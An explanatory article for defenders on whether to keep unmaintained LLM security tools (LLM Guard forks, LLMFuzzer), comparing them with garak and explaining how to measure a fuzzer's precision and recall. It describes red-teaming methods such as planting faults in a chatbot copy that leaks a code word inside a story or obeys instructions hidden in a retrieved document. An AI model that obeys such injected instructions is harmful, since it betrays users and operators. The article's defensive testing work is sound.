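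Users can easily miss a fork's repairs. For example, the installation instructions for LLM Guard Rails 0.3.17 mistakenly named the original package, "llm-guard". Anyone who followed them would have got the old code while believing they had the fixes. The maintainer corrected the command in 0.3.18.

Users of the original won't receive the fork automatically either, because it has a different name. Cloudsmith's package listing, *llm-guard*, shows about 59,800 weekly downloads of LLM Guard seven months after its last release. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users is probably much smaller, but many applications may still depend on the old version.

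### When a fork repeats the original problem

A fork has the same problem as the original project if its owner has no more time or money than the previous one. A fork that nobody maintains is no better than the archived repository. It can be worse if its name includes "maintained", because people may keep trusting it long after the work has stopped.

A fork has the same problem if its maintainer repairs only the code, because an attack tool's prompts and evaluators also go out of date, as do a guardrail's detection models. A fork of LLMFuzzer that worked with the latest Python but kept its 2023 attacks would run more reliably, but its results would still be outdated.

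Ben argues that a private fork makes sense only when a company has to run its security software from source code it controls and has the staff to maintain it indefinitely. This seems too strict. A team that needs two months to replace a guardrail might reasonably fork it to close one security hole in the meantime. The team should set an end date, or the fork may become permanent.

Developers can often avoid a fork by building on a project that others still maintain. Mozilla built on garak, adding a graphical interface, scheduled scans and comparisons between models. NVIDIA still maintains the connectors and most of the attacks, so Mozilla's team has less to maintain than it would with its own tool.

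### A frozen attack tool and a frozen guardrail

The main danger of using an unmaintained attack tool is that its attacks may fail and lead a team to conclude, wrongly, that its model is safe. The team can reduce that risk by also running a current tool. If the old tool breaks, customers won't notice.

An unmaintained guardrail handles live traffic, so its weaknesses affect users directly. Attackers can send it new kinds of prompt injection every day. Ben gives the example of a check for leaked passwords and access keys, which can't recognise a key format that a provider introduced after the last update. The guardrail also processes text from strangers, who may be able to exploit a security hole in the guardrail itself. An attack tool on an isolated machine is much harder for them to reach.

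The decline can be large even if the guardrail works as well as ever on old attacks. Suppose it stops 95% of the attacks its developers knew about and 40% of newer ones. If 10% of 1,000 monthly attempts are newer attacks, about 105 attempts get through. If that share later rises to 60%, 380 get through.

But switching the guardrail off would let all 1,000 through. A team should usually keep it running until a replacement is ready, unless attackers can exploit a hole in it. Cankurt similarly considers LLM Guard acceptable for a team that already uses it and needs time to move.

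LLM Guard's limit on prompt length, its list of banned phrases and its check that a reply is valid JSON (a common data format) will work as well in five years as they do now, but its prompt injection models won't. Ben recommends listing the checks an application uses before replacing anything, which is good advice whichever product the team chooses. He expects most teams to find about four.

Ben's advice on what to buy deserves more caution, because Grepture sells a replacement. He favours a gateway, a service that checks all traffic between an application and its model, over a library that developers have to call wherever their code needs a check. A gateway catches requests that a developer forgot to check, if they pass through it. Ben concedes that gateways usually lack some of LLM Guard's less common checks, such as the one for bias.

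Other sources on replacements have interests too. Mozilla sells a managed edition of its scanner. Augustus (2026) is a free scanner with more than 210 attacks, and its project page contrasts it with "research-oriented tools". Cankurt, who reviews products on a software site, suggests two maintained guardrails, NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI.

A maintained package can also be dangerous to install. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* records that an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI on PyPI on 11 May 2026. Researchers identified it within about two hours and PyPI quarantined the package, but anyone who installed that version in the meantime was exposed. Teams that wait a few days before installing a new release would avoid most such attacks, but they would also get urgent fixes later.

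### Deciding what to do with LLMFuzzer

A defender can decide whether to keep an old attack tool by asking five questions. The answers below for LLMFuzzer are based on its project page and on what other tools offer, not on a test run.

**Does it run in isolation?** The defender installs LLMFuzzer on an isolated virtual machine and allows perhaps half a day to get it running. The instructions are to copy the code, install the listed packages, edit one settings file and start the program. If a package no longer installs, the defender could try an older version of Python. If the tool doesn't run by the end of that time, the defender can read the attacks as text and skip to the last question.

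An unmaintained tool may not be able to connect to the application a defender wants to test now. LLMFuzzer's sample settings name one field for the question and one for the answer, which suits a chatbot with a simple web interface. An application that expects the whole conversation with each message, or sends its answer in fragments, would probably need extra code. The developer planned more connectors but never marked them as finished.

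The sample settings also use a session cookie to log in. If the cookie expires during a run, the application might return login pages instead of answers, and the tool could score those pages as replies. The defender should therefore read some replies from the end of the run as well as the beginning.

A defender can check the tool's scoring against a hand-labelled sample. Suppose the defender labels 60 replies and finds 20 successful attacks, and the tool's evaluator flags 15 of those 20 and three of the other 40. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that are real successes, is 83%, and its recall, the share of real successes that it flags, is 75%.

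garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* combines the two in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here the score is 0.79, which garak's developers class as good. They calculate a confidence interval only for samples of at least 50 replies, so 60 is just enough.

The F1 score depends heavily on how many attacks in the sample succeeded. If only 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the same evaluator, with the same error rates, will catch 15 and raise about 74 false alarms. Precision falls to 17% and the F1 score to a poor 0.28. Recall matters most to a defender looking for reassurance, because missed successes lead to false confidence.

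A defender can test whether a tool finds planted faults by copying the chatbot and weakening the copy in realistic ways. One copy might reveal the code word "heron" when the request is part of a story. Another might obey instructions hidden in a retrieved document. LLMFuzzer could find the first fault if its attacks include a story. It would probably miss the second, however good its attacks are, because its settings let it write only in the question field, not in the document.

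**Does a maintained tool already cover its attacks?** This question comes last because a defender who has run the tool knows which attacks are worth comparing. But a defender short of time should ask it first, since answering it takes only reading and could make the other four questions unnecessary.

garak is an obvious candidate. It can connect to custom web interfaces, according to AppSec Santa, so it could probably reach the same chatbots as LLMFuzzer. It also has several families of prompt injection, including instructions hidden in reports and CVs. Starlog's article describes LLMFuzzer's own attacks as basic, and if that is right, garak probably covers most of them.

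The defender has to check that garak's default scan sends those attacks. Of the 19 modules in its "do anything now" family of jailbreaks, 14 are off by default and in the lowest of four tiers. garak's developers use that tier for modules that are duplicated, deprecated, unstable or not really attacks, and they consider it safe to ignore for now. If an old prompt from LLMFuzzer matches one of those 14 modules, the defender would have to switch that module on.

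On this evidence, few defenders have a reason to keep running LLMFuzzer. They could sensibly scan with garak and add any LLMFuzzer prompts that garak lacks. If one of those prompts works on the chatbot, they can keep it as a regression test. Students can still use LLMFuzzer itself.
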